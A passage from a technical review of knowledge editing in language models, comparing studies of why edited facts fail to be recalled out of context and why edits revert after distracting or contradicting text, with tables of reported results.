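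Nor is it clear whether HPSE reduces the positional decline. Liu and colleagues report only averages over all the facts in a passage.

### Many edits in a row

A deployed model would need one edit after another. Liu and colleagues applied up to 100 edits in sequence and tested the model after the last one. Each MQuAKE edit in the table covers two to four facts.

| Edits made | LoRA on Qwen2.5, single facts | FT-M on Gemma2, single facts | LoRA on Qwen3, direct questions | LoRA on Qwen3, chained questions |
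|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6 → 58.5 | 19.1 → 23.4 | 68.3 → 82.8 | 41.3 → 50.0 |
| 10 | 38.0 → 47.2 | 23.2 → 28.9 | 14.9 → 41.5 | 16.0 → 27.0 |
| 20 | 33.6 → 40.0 | 28.9 → 27.8 | 8.7 → 26.9 | 14.0 → 18.0 |
| 50 | 36.3 → 35.6 | 30.5 → 17.7 | 4.2 → 12.8 | 7.0 → 8.0 |
| 100 | 16.1 → 28.3 | 29.1 → 30.0 | 3.6 → 10.3 | 14.0 → 17.0 |

HPSE usually helps, but it doesn't stop the forgetting. On Qwen3, direct recall with HPSE falls from 82.8 per cent after one edit to 10.3 per cent after 100. By then, its relative advantage over plain LoRA can look very large because plain LoRA's recall is close to zero.

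Liu and colleagues count improvements in 29 of 32 sequential settings and describe the three exceptions as within one point on average. After 50 edits to Gemma2, FT-M's recall of single facts drops from 30.5 to 17.7 with HPSE, but the average barely changes because it also includes diversity and whole-passage recall, which both improve.

The teacher's interventions seem to matter more as edits accumulate. After ten edits with LoRA on Qwen2.5, replacing the student's own answers with mixed ones, while keeping the passage loss, raised the score on single facts from 42.0 to 47.2 and on chained questions from 25.0 to 31.0. After a single edit, the same change made no difference to the score on single facts.

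## Is the fact stored but out of reach, or was it never learned well?

Researchers disagree about what an edit leaves in the weights when the model can recite a passage but can't answer questions about it. Zhou and colleagues write that training encodes the facts, but the model can't access them without the right text. Wu and colleagues think the model never learns the later facts well enough. Wang and colleagues think the edit fails to put the facts into the lower layers, where the model needs them. The explanation behind HPSE, a lack of practice, is closest to Zhou and colleagues' because it also assumes the model can produce each fact as part of the passage.

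Zhou and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this. In their conclusion they describe edited knowledge as "not truly internalized", which Wu and colleagues could accept. Taken in their strict forms, though, the three accounts predict different results:

| Test | Access fails | Late facts under-learned | Facts missing from lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall by position | Declines | Declines | Flat |
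| More steps on the same passage | No help | Little help once the loss is near zero | No help |
| Restoring the preceding text | Helps far more than in an unedited model | Helps about as much as in an unedited model | No clear prediction |
| Editing lower layers | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Better recall |

### How much an edit has to store

The edit must have stored some of the passage in the weights, including something about the facts late in the passage. After FT-M, Qwen2.5 reproduces nearly all of an UnKEBench passage from the editing question alone, including the passage's invented details, which an unedited model couldn't do.

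The edited model may have stored less of the fact than its recitation suggests. When the model recites the passage, the words it has already produced help it predict the next one, so the edit has less to add. Suppose an unedited model gives "cardiologist" a probability of 2 per cent after a bare question about Marek Edelman, and the edit raises the word's probability to 99 per cent after the preceding text of the passage. The table shows the results if the edit adds the same amount to the log-odds with and without that text.

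| Unedited model, after the preceding text | Log-odds the edit must add | Edited model, after the bare question |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.5 | 99% |
| 30% | 5.4 | 82% |
| 90% | 2.4 | 18% |

Under-learning alone therefore causes a failure only if the preceding text makes the answer very likely. The text may do that for a vague phrase about someone's dedication, but it is unlikely to do so for an invented date or the name of a church. If a model recites such a detail correctly but can't give it in answer to a question, the edit has stored a good deal that doesn't carry over to the question. For arbitrary details, then, it is more plausible that the fact is stored but out of reach.

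Neither account explains why recall is already poor at the start of the passage. On the first UnKEBench question, Qwen2.5 recovered only 22.3 per cent of the key phrases after FT-M and 49.8 per cent after LoRA. The order of the questions only roughly matches the order of the facts in the passage, but these facts should have little before them except the editing question. Much of the failure must come from changing the question, with the rest of the passage making it worse.

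### Training for longer

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model simply needed more training. They edited the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B for 10, 20 and 30 steps and found the same positional decline each time. Extra steps could also severely reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. They suspect that too much training harms the model's general abilities and brings out wrong answers from its earlier knowledge. They conclude that context reliance doesn't come from insufficient learning.

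The experiment rules out the simplest kind of insufficient learning, in which the edit stops too early, but not the kind that Wu and colleagues propose. They claim that the passage loss reaches zero before the model can recall the fact on its own, so further steps on the same loss have almost nothing to correct. When a token's probability is 99 per cent, its training signal is 0.01, compared with 0.98 at 2 per cent. Ten more steps at 99 per cent therefore add up to about a tenth of one early step.

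Zhou and colleagues usually stop an edit once the loss is low, but they don't say whether they turned this rule off for the longer runs. If they left it on, many of the 20-step and 30-step edits could be identical.

The drop in accuracy on ordinary questions suggests that the later training steps do harm, either to the model in general or by fitting it more tightly to the passage. If the model had merely under-learned the facts, extra training should have improved its accuracy a little, or at worst left it unchanged. The theorem about context reliance doesn't predict such harm, because it covers only a single training step.

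A fairer test of under-learning would keep the training signal from vanishing. FOVEATED is designed to do this by disturbing the position of the earlier text, and it improves recall without extra steps. But recall still declines with position, which is hard to explain if a weak signal is the main cause.

### What the recovery test leaves open

The best evidence that the fact is stored but out of reach comes from the recovery test, in which the model answers the same question with and without the preceding text. The right answer is much more probable when the text is included. But the text could make the answer easier to guess whether or not the edit stored it. Wu and colleagues found that an unedited model also predicts the later parts of these passages better than the earlier ones.

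The obvious control is to also run the test on the unedited model. Zhou and colleagues don't mention this baseline in their discussion of the results or in the plot's caption.

The first sentence of the passage about Maurice Le Boucher introduces him as an organist with over 20 years' experience. From that, a model could easily predict the answer to the second question, that he has performed in "various churches and concert halls across the country". The answer to the third, that he now plays at St. Mary's Church, would be much harder to predict. A rise in an answer's probability is therefore much better evidence of a stored fact for the third question than for the second.

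Two quantities would separate storage from guessing. Let $a$ be the right answer, $q$ the question and $c$ the preceding text, with $P_0$ for the unedited model and $P_\theta$ for the edited one. Then the effect of the edit with and without the text is

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_{\text{text}} &= \operatorname{logit} P_\theta(a \mid c,q) - \operatorname{logit} P_0(a \mid c,q),\\
E_{\text{bare}} &= \operatorname{logit} P_\theta(a \mid q) - \operatorname{logit} P_0(a \mid q),
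\end{aligned}
$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. If access is the problem, $E_{\text{text}}$ should be large and $E_{\text{bare}}$ small. If the model has under-learned a late fact, both should be small and roughly equal.

For example, suppose restoring the text raises the answer's probability from 5 to 85 per cent in the edited model and from 2 to 30 per cent in the unedited one. Measured in log-odds, about two thirds of the edited model's gain would have happened without any edit. Only the remaining third supports the view that the fact is stored but out of reach.

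Zhou and colleagues report that the probability almost recovers, which still supports that account because an unedited model is unlikely to be nearly certain of invented details. But without the baseline, we can't tell how much of the recovery depends on the edit.

### Facts that come up too easily

Earlier work on single facts found what looks like the reverse problem. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) edited models with claims such as "Steve Jobs founded Microsoft". The edited models then gave "Steve Jobs" a high probability even in answer to questions about something else. Four of these researchers also worked on the context-reliance paper.

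Part of the EVOKE benchmark checks whether the model recalls the edit. The other questions mention or imply part of the edit but have a different right answer. For these, the table gives the average probability, in per cent, that GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, assigns to the edited answer. The example questions all relate to the Microsoft edit.

| Question | Unedited | ROME | ROME with LTI |
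|---|---|---|---|
| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.3 | 41.0 | 11.1 |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.6 | 54.2 | 10.2 |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| The Amazon question, after a sentence restating the edit | 4.6 | 26.1 | 8.9 |

ROME ties the new answer mainly to the subject, so almost any question about Microsoft triggers it. Plain fine-tuning also ties it to the relation, and the fine-tuned model gives the edited answer a probability of 56.5 per cent on questions like the one about Amazon's founder.

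The edit also made the facts more usable. On questions like the one about the university, the probability of the right answer rose from 5.2 to 18.0 per cent with ROME. But the probability of the edited answer rose even more, and the share of questions on which the model ranked the right answer above the edited one fell from 94.2 to 34.9 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues propose Learn the Inference (LTI), which trains the edited model to behave as the unedited one does with the new fact in its prompt, much like self-distillation. LTI raised that share to 69.8 per cent, while the model's success on reworded versions of the editing question fell only from 99.3 to 96.3 per cent. Training on paraphrases of the edit improved answers to reworded questions but worsened answers to every other kind, possibly because it taught the model to give the same answer however the question was phrased.

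In these experiments, the edit clearly stored the fact but tied it to the wrong cues. A model edited on the Kalevi Kull passage does something similar when it answers a question about his childhood by reciting the clause about his birth certificate. This similarity makes it more plausible that passage editing also stores facts that the model then fails to access. But the targets in EVOKE are short answers with no sentences before them, so results on it can't explain why recall declines for facts later in the passage.

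### Overfitted and under-learned at once

*Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied overfitting token by token. Tianci Liu and Haoyu Wang co-wrote it and later worked on both HPSE and FOVEATED.

In one experiment that used LoRA to edit facts into Llama2-7B, the loss on reworded versions of the editing question kept falling during training. The loss on questions that require reasoning from the new fact fell at first but then climbed well above its level before the edit.

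Liu and colleagues think the cause is that some tokens are much easier to learn than others. If the new president is Donald Trump, the model has to learn "Donald", but can mostly predict "Trump" from that. Training continues until the model has learned the hard tokens, and meanwhile keeps raising the probability of the easy ones. Liu and colleagues count a token as overfitted once its log-probability exceeds what the unedited model gives to text it generates itself.

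Their remedy, OVERTONE, changes the training target for each token. Ordinary training aims to give the right token a probability of 100 per cent. OVERTONE aims for a mixture of the right token and the model's own current predictions, and stops training on a token once the model is close enough to this target. With LoRA on Llama2-7B, the score on reasoning questions from ZsRE, a set of single-fact edits, rose from 23.3 to 61.2, while the score on reworded questions fell from 100 to 94.3. With FT-M, the reasoning score rose only from 54.3 to 57.1.

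Removing the stopping rule erased most of LoRA's gain and lowered the reasoning score to 26.6, so continuing to train on tokens the model already predicts well seems to do real harm, at least with LoRA. The gain also shrank when the target used the unedited model's predictions instead of the current ones, which lowered the score to 36.3.

This can be true even if Wu and colleagues are right that such tokens get too little training, because a token can be overfitted after the preceding text and under-learned after a bare question. Suppose the unedited model gives "cardiologist" a probability of 90 per cent after the preceding text, and typically gives its own choices 85 per cent. By the definition above, "cardiologist" is overfitted before training begins, and raising it to 99 per cent increases the overfitting. After a bare question, the same edit might leave it at only 18 per cent, as in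 the earlier calculation.

However, the remedies treat easily predicted tokens in opposite ways. OVERTONE trains less on them, while FOVEATED makes them harder to predict so that the model trains on them more. Both can work because they were tested on different tasks. OVERTONE improved reasoning from single facts, and FOVEATED improved direct recall of facts from passages. Wu and colleagues didn't include OVERTONE among the five editors they tested, so their results don't show which approach is better for late facts.

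### Which accounts can be true together

The access account and the under-learning account can both be partly right. When earlier text in the passage helps the model predict a later fact, the edit can store less about that fact, and training can tie what it does store to that text. The balance probably varies from fact to fact, with under-learning mattering more for details that the passage makes easy to guess. The accounts conflict only in their extreme forms, in which the edit either stored every fact fully or hardly stored the late ones at all.

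Wang and colleagues could also be right that the model has learned a text instead of separate facts. Their claim about layers is harder to defend. UnKE, which edits only layer 7, matched FABLE's recall of single facts once it had the same generated questions. When Wang and colleagues wrote the answers into one layer at a time, layer 3, the lowest they tried, gave the worst Hit Rate (48.3, compared with 53.7 for layer 6).

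Zhou and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction when they fine-tuned Llama3 on the short statements in MQuAKE. When they edited the very first layer instead of their usual late one, the model preferred the new answer to the old one on 47.0 per cent of chained questions, down from 71.7 per cent. Exact matches fell from 5.6 to 0.2 per cent. Both experiments count against the idea that recall fails because the edit is made in too late a layer, though neither shows where a model normally stores its facts.

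### Experiments that would separate them

The most useful experiment would be a recovery test with better controls. Researchers could ask each question on its own and then after three different texts, none of which contains the answer:

- the part of the passage that comes before the fact
- unrelated text of the same length, taken from another passage
- a newly written text about the same person, with none of the passage's wording or facts

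They would run all four versions on both the edited and the unedited model and compare the log-odds. If the edit tied the fact to the passage, only the original text should help the edited model much more than the unedited one, and late facts should benefit most. If the unrelated text works just as well, the edited model may simply do better with longer inputs. If the new text about the same person works, the model needs text that identifies the person, and the passage's wording matters less. If the edited model never learned the fact well, it should differ little from the unedited model after any of these texts.

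Another experiment would measure how quickly the model relearns a fact. Researchers could train the edited model on a question and its answer, without the passage, and count the steps until the answer reaches a probability of 50 per cent. They would do the same with a model edited on an unrelated passage, because any edit could change how fast a model learns. Each fact would need a fresh copy of the edited model, so that training on one fact doesn't help with the next.

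A fact that the edit stored should take fewer training steps to relearn than a new fact takes to learn. If the model stored the facts and only fails to access them, this reduction should be about as large for facts late in the passage as for early ones. If the model learned the late facts less well, the reduction should be smaller the later a fact appears.

A direct comparison of OVERTONE and FOVEATED could settle whether easy tokens need more training or less. Researchers would edit copies of a model on the same passages using OVERTONE, FOVEATED and ordinary training, with the same editor and learning rate. They would group the facts by the probability the unedited model assigned to each answer given the preceding text. If under-learning is the problem, FOVEATED should improve recall most for the most predictable answers, and OVERTONE's stopping rule should worsen recall of those answers.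 If overfitting is the problem, the stopping rule should improve it.

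## Does the failure come from editing or from next-token training in general?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that pretraining may tie knowledge to its context just as editing does, because both use next-token prediction. They didn't test this, but other researchers had already found much the same failure in models trained without editing. The failure occurs when each fact appears in only one fixed text, even if the model is trained on that text hundreds of times.

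### Moving one sentence through a document

Saito, Sohn and colleagues described the positional decline in *Where is the answer?* (2024), two years before the work on editing. They trained Llama-2 Chat models, now several generations old, on Wikipedia summaries of 2,385 films. Training repeated each summary about 100 times and mixed in questions and answers on 1,785 of the films. The test questions covered 500 of the remaining films.

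One of their experiments rules out the possibility that the facts that come late in a summary are just harder to recall. They moved the first sentence of every summary to second, third, fourth or fifth place and trained a separate model for each position. Accuracy on the same questions about that sentence fell sharply when it was in the middle or near the end.

The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the moved sentence without the text before it. All the models predicted their own training documents almost perfectly, but the later the sentence had appeared in the training document, the worse they predicted it on its own. This is close to a recovery test. Since the sentence is always the same, the result can't come from some sentences being easier to guess than others. The test doesn't show whether the model stored the sentence but couldn't recall it or never learned it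 well, because either would make the sentence hard to predict alone.

The table shows results for summaries in their original order. Each score is the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly, grouped by the sentence that contains the answer.

| Model and training | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
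| 7B, four added rewrites | 58.1 | 12.3 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 13.2 |
| 7B, shuffled sentences | 51.6 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| 7B, token noise | 60.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| 70B, plain | 65.3 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| 70B, token noise | 70.8 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 39.5 | 38.0 | 36.0 |

With plain training, the 7B model's whole decline comes between the first sentence and the second. Saito and colleagues think this is partly because the first sentence tends to contain simple facts, such as who made the film. Training for twice as long helped mainly with the first sentence.

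Between the first sentence and the last group, the 70B model's score falls by 42 points and the 7B model's by 30. However, the 70B model loses a smaller share of its starting score (65 per cent, compared with 74). This supports the idea that larger edited models decline more steeply partly because they start higher.

Token noise replaces a random share of the input tokens but leaves the prediction targets alone. If $\tilde{x}$ stands for the corrupted text, the loss is

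$$
L_{\text{noise}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P(x_{t+1}\mid \tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_t;\,\theta).
$$

In the passage about Marek Edelman, the noise might replace "London" with a random word on one pass and leave it unchanged on the next, so the model can't rely on it when predicting "cardiologist". In the moved-sentence experiment, the 70B model trained this way lost less than 2 per cent of accuracy across positions. This is good evidence that dependence on earlier tokens causes much of the decline. In the original documents, noise mainly helps the 70B model with later sentences, adding 12 to 22 points, compared with 5.5 for the first. The 7B model gains 19 points on the first sentence and 11 to 21 on later ones. Saito and colleagues think the first sentence can benefit because an answer near the end of a long sentence also has many words before it. *KItCAT* (2026) also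 corrupts the input to teach models new knowledge.

### One biography, repeated 540 times

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found an even larger failure in models trained from scratch. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving six facts in a fixed order, one per sentence: birth date, birthplace, university, subject studied, employer and city of work. The person's name appeared only in the first sentence. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on the biographies for about 540 passes, until it predicted the facts with over 99 per cent accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

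| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

With one biography in the fixed order, which always put the birth date first, the model got 33 per cent of birth dates right but did poorly on the other facts. A model over five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, still failed. Every row of the table used the same amount of training, so a model given five versions was trained on each one only about 108 times, and the gains therefore come from variety rather than from extra training.

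Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for the facts inside the models. They froze each model and trained a small classifier to predict a person's employer from the hidden states at several points in the biography. For the model trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier did little better than guessing until the word just before the employer. For the model trained on five reworded and reordered versions, it was almost always correct even before any of the six facts had appeared. They conclude that the first model had learned something like "the person born on this date who went to this university works at Meta", instead of linking the employer to the name.

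Repeating the person's full name has a similar effect. With two wordings in the fixed order, the classifier identified the start of the employer's name at the earliest point 3.0 per cent of the time. This rose to 99.6 per cent when every sentence used the full name instead of a pronoun. So pronouns may explain much of why splitting passages into sentences did not help edited models.

Later work has kept the design and confirmed the main result. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that random ordering is critical and that the wording must also vary somewhat. Researchers now generate far more text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses 200 to 300 short documents per entity in each language.

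### Other training objectives and longer texts

Training a model to predict hidden words can also tie facts to their surroundings, as next-token prediction does. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-style model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. It learned birth dates and subjects of study well but struggled with birthplaces. The name of a city is easy to predict from the state that follows it, so the model learned that link instead of the link to the person.

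Varying the order of prediction may help more. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares next-token models with diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in many orders. Diffusion models kept benefiting from repeated data for up to 100 passes, while next-token models levelled off much sooner. But the study measured loss and benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether diffusion models recall individual facts better.

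Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) found in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* that, after ordinary pretraining, recitation depends heavily on whether the prompt includes the start of the text. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, including 8,192-token book excerpts repeated up to 128 times. Given the first 50 tokens, the 8B model recited the next 8,000 perfectly for 248 of the 500 most repeated excerpts. When the prompt skipped the first 64 or 128 tokens, recitation dropped, and even much longer prompts didn't fully restore it.

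This resembles context reliance, since the model needs text that has little to do with the words it must produce next. But Xu and colleagues tested recitation rather than question answering. Skipping the opening also shifts the position of everything after it, which could cause part of the drop.

The contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found doesn't depend on an editing method either. It appeared at every model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and also when they trained on paraphrases and implications of the news instead of questions. They warn that shadowing may make models learn poorly from textbooks and scientific papers, which often state a definition and then use it.

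### Why rewriting helped these models but not edited ones

Rewriting raised accuracy on the biographies to 96.6 per cent, whereas paraphrasing the passage made edited models worse at every position. The positional decline probably remained because of a difference in sentence order. Zhou and colleagues describe paraphrases that vary in syntax and style but don't mention reordering the sentences.

The results for Llama-2 support the same conclusion. Saito and colleagues asked ChatGPT to vary the sentence order in its four rewrites, but it mostly kept the original order. The rewrites added 17 points for the first sentence and only 2.5 for the last group. Shuffling the original sentences without rewording them added 11 points for the first sentence and 9 for the last group.

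The number of paraphrases probably matters less. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many they used. Park and colleagues generated 1,024 training conversations per news item, and paraphrases still did little, while questions and answers written by the model worked well. However, most of the news items are a single sentence, so there was no order to vary. Their questions also often require reasoning from the news.

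The length of training could explain why paraphrasing lowered recall overall. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that repeating one text helps for about 20 exposures, after which the model overfits and its performance drops sharply. Paraphrases prevent this drop in models with at least 7 billion parameters but slightly hurt 1-billion-parameter models. With large batches, which mix in more unrelated text, paraphrases don't consistently help.

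Paraphrases would then help mainly by preventing damage from too much repetition. An edit of at most 25 steps may do little such damage, although its steps are consecutive and aren't comparable with exposures spread through pretraining. If several versions shared those 25 steps, the model may also have learned each less well.

Varied biographies of other people also improved the biography models' recall. Allen-Zhu and Li took the model that scored 4.4 per cent and added another 100,000 people to its training data, each with five varied biographies. Accuracy on the original people rose to 86.8 per cent, even though their own biographies hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. An edit on one passage provides no such examples. Still, the pretraining data for Llama3 and Qwen2.5 must have included many varied biographies, and this didn't prevent the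 failure after editing.

### Facts with no passage before them

Some of the failure has nothing to do with preceding sentences. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, used single statements of the form "The capital of X is Y" about invented countries. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages:

1. Both copies learned the same 1,000 facts. One saw them only as statements, and the other also saw them as questions, commands and other forms.
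2. Both copies then trained on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

Both copies completed the new statements correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. Given the list entry "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, the first copy was right 0 per cent of the time and the second 97.7 per cent. The first copy still scored zero after training on the new facts for four times as long.

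For a copy trained only on statements, accuracy depended mostly on how many of the last few words before the answer matched the training sentence. It was 2 per cent when only one word matched and 97 per cent when four did. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text in front did not change accuracy.

This helps explain why edited models often fail even on the first fact in a passage, which has no sentence before it. It also supports the suspicion that COIN does well on unfinished statements because they end in the same words as its training windows. Training on reworded statements is a poor substitute for training on other ways of asking. When Jang and colleagues added 5 per cent exposure to other forms, accuracy on the list entry reached 38.1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for reworded statements.

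However, a lack of training on questions can't explain the positional decline. The Llama-2 models were trained on thousands of questions about other films alongside the summaries, and they still did badly on facts that came after the first sentence. Training on a much higher proportion of questions may help. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions in from the start, making up 80 per cent of the training, accuracy with one fixed biography rose from 9.7 to 86.6 per cent.

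### How much of this applies to pretrained models

The failure comes from training on one fixed text, and repeating the text doesn't fix it. Facts that appear in many documents mostly avoid it, because pretraining presents them in different words and orders, often next to the subject's name. A fact that appears in only one document, or in many copies of that document, is probably as hard to recall as one from an editing passage.

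That last step is still an inference. The biography models were small and trained on sentences generated from templates, while Saito and colleagues trained finished models further. A direct test would take facts that each appear in only one document of an open pretraining corpus and ask a model trained on that corpus about each fact, with and without the text that precedes it in the document.

The obvious experiment for editing is to train on several versions of the passage, each with the sentences in a different order and full names in place of pronouns. Each version would get as many training passes as a normal edit gives its single passage. If the positional decline disappeared, much of the problem would lie in the choice of training text, and editors could fix that part without a new loss function. Some passages would be hard to reorder, though, because their later sentences only make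 sense after the earlier ones.

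## When text before the question brings back the old fact

Context reliance makes an edited model fail when earlier text is missing. Edits of single facts often fail in the opposite way, where the model gives the new answer to a bare question but returns to the old one when other text comes first. In an example from *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon. When a question about who develops the iPhone comes first, the edited model again gives Apple as Cook's employer.

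### How CHED builds distracting text

To measure this failure, Park and colleagues built the benchmark CHED, which adds short texts to 21,782 edits from CounterFact. They started from the words that Wikidata links directly to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. Rare words lowered the success rate most. After MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B, the rate was 90.9 per cent with no text in front, 88.0 after sentences built on common words linked to the old answer, and 72.7 after sentences built on rare ones. For each entity, they therefore took the ten rarest linked words and kept the five closest to it in meaning. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words containing each word.

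For an edit that turns Michael Jordan from a basketball player into a soccer player, the test goes as follows:

1. Edit the model so that it completes "Michael Jordan is a professional" with "soccer".
2. Choose a word linked to basketball, such as FIBA, the sport's international federation.
3. Put a sentence about it in front of the statement: "FIBA regulates international competitions, ensuring fair play among teams worldwide."
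4. Let the model write up to 50 tokens, and count a success only if "soccer" appears and "basketball" does not.

Other CHED sentences name the subject, the old answer or the new answer outright. One says that "he" started playing basketball in high school. Neither this sentence nor the one about FIBA contradicts the edit, because a professional soccer player could have played basketball at school.

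### How far success falls

Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits with each of several methods, including their own, CoRE. JEEP, PMET and EMMET are locate-then-edit methods related to MEMIT. The table gives success rates for Llama3-8B as percentages. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks, which was 49.9 before editing.

| Editor | No text | Text related to old answer | Text naming old answer | General ability |
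|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 72.7 | 46.4 | 47.1 |
| JEEP | 73.5 | 56.0 | 35.9 | 45.9 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 57.6 | 36.0 | 48.5 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 90.5 | 78.0 | 7.4 |
| FT-M | 73.7 | 63.7 | 67.0 | 16.6 |
| CoRE | 92.4 | 83.1 | 55.4 | 47.6 |

Naming the old answer before the question halves MEMIT's success rate. The paper's headline figure for such text, a 38.2 per cent decline, is relative and averaged over all the editors, including two versions of CoRE. EMMET and FT-M seem to resist distraction best, but they also ruined the model's general ability, and a damaged model that repeats the new answer after any input would do well on this test.

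The content of the text matters more than its presence. In a separate test that scored only the first ten tokens, MEMIT succeeded 92.4 per cent of the time after random sentences and 86.5 per cent after the CHED sentences related to the old answer. When the same texts came as a user's message, the rates fell to 87.4 and 73.9 per cent. Park and colleagues suspect that chat training makes models give extra weight to what users write.

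The strict scoring probably exaggerates the failure. One edit made Dutch the mother tongue of the actor Jalil Lespert. The model answered "Dutch" but added that Lespert also understands French, the old answer, so the edit counted as failed. Text that names the old answer makes such mentions more likely even if the edit holds. Longer answers also lower the score. When the text was related to the old answer, MEMIT's success rate was 86.5 per cent over ten tokens but 72.7 per cent over fifty. If both tests used the same edits, about one answer in seven gave the new fact first and brought up the old one later. Some of these answers would be real reversals, while others would only mention the old fact in passing.

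### How CoRE makes edits less sensitive to context

CoRE changes the first half of a MEMIT edit, the search for a hidden state $v$ that produces the new answer. MEMIT runs this search with several short texts in front of the statement, but these begin with neutral words such as "The" or "Because" and have little to do with the fact. CoRE instead uses 15 sentences, five each about the subject, the old answer and the new answer.

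It also penalises differences between the hidden states that follow these sentences. Park and colleagues had found that a MEMIT edit makes the states differ more from one context to another than they did before, especially in later layers. They took this as a sign of overfitting to particular contexts. Their objective is

$$
L_{\text{CoRE}}(v) = L_{\text{MEMIT}}(v) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{L}|\,D}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\;\sum_{1\le i<j\le N}\big\lVert h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\big\rVert^2,
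$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ after the $i$-th sentence, $D$ is the length of a state, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers compared. With $N = 15$ sentences there are 105 pairs at each layer. On Llama3, the penalty covers all 28 layers after the edited one, with a weight of $\lambda = 0.04$. The MEMIT term makes the new answer likely, and the penalty makes the model reach it in a similar way whatever came before.

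When text related to the old answer came before the question, the new sentences alone raised success on Llama3 from 72.7 to 80.1 per cent, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.1. When the text named the old answer, the new sentences raised success from 46.4 to 49.8 per cent, and the penalty raised it to 55.4. CoRE's training sentences also name the old answer, so it still fails almost half the time on a kind of text it trained with. The results on related words, which it didn't train with, are better evidence that the method generalises.

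On Mistral-7B, CoRE improved on MEMIT by about as much. But on the older GPT-J, PMET and EMMET did slightly better than CoRE when the text before the question named the old answer, and neither damaged the model much.

### Text that contradicts the edit

*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) reports tests of edited models with more hostile text. The models returned to the original answer in 38 per cent of dialogues, and in another 22 per cent they gave up the new answer without settling on the old one. In one dialogue, a model edited to name Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery* first gave that answer, then said that Dawkins is a biologist and retracted it.

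Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, put three kinds of text before the statement: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama3-8B then gave the old answer. Nearly all these edits had worked when the model was given the statement alone.

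| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues kept a test case only if the old answer had already come back after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or a third method, MEND, so these are not failure rates for ordinary edits. This selection should make ROME and MEMIT look worse, yet AlphaEdit and PMET did worse than both when a summary or repetition came before the question. MEMIT's rate with a Wikipedia summary also varied by model, from 34.5 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B to 74.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B.

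They also found that a few attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) in late layers brought the old answer into the state from which the model predicts the next word. Switching these heads off after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent, but raised the new answer's only from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent. ROME and MEMIT change feed-forward weights and leave attention weights alone, so the old answer probably returns because the edit adds a new answer without removing the old one.

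Prompts that openly question the new answer can be even more damaging. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested 120 edits to Llama2-7B. MEMIT's success rate fell from 100 per cent to 12 per cent after a prompt that cast doubt on the new answer, and to 54 per cent after one that suggested the old answer was correct. With the same prompts, ROME's fell from 100 per cent to 3 and 41 per cent respectively. *SAKE* (2025) points out that the first prompt is repetitive and often makes models copy their input, so some of these failures may not be returns to the old answer.

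SAKE is also the name of an editing method that did well here, with success rates of 92 and 96 per cent. A detector checks whether the prompt concerns the edited fact, and if it does, the method shifts the model's hidden states towards the new answer without changing its weights. MEGA, by Cao and colleagues, makes a similar shift in more layers and scored 100 and 97 per cent.

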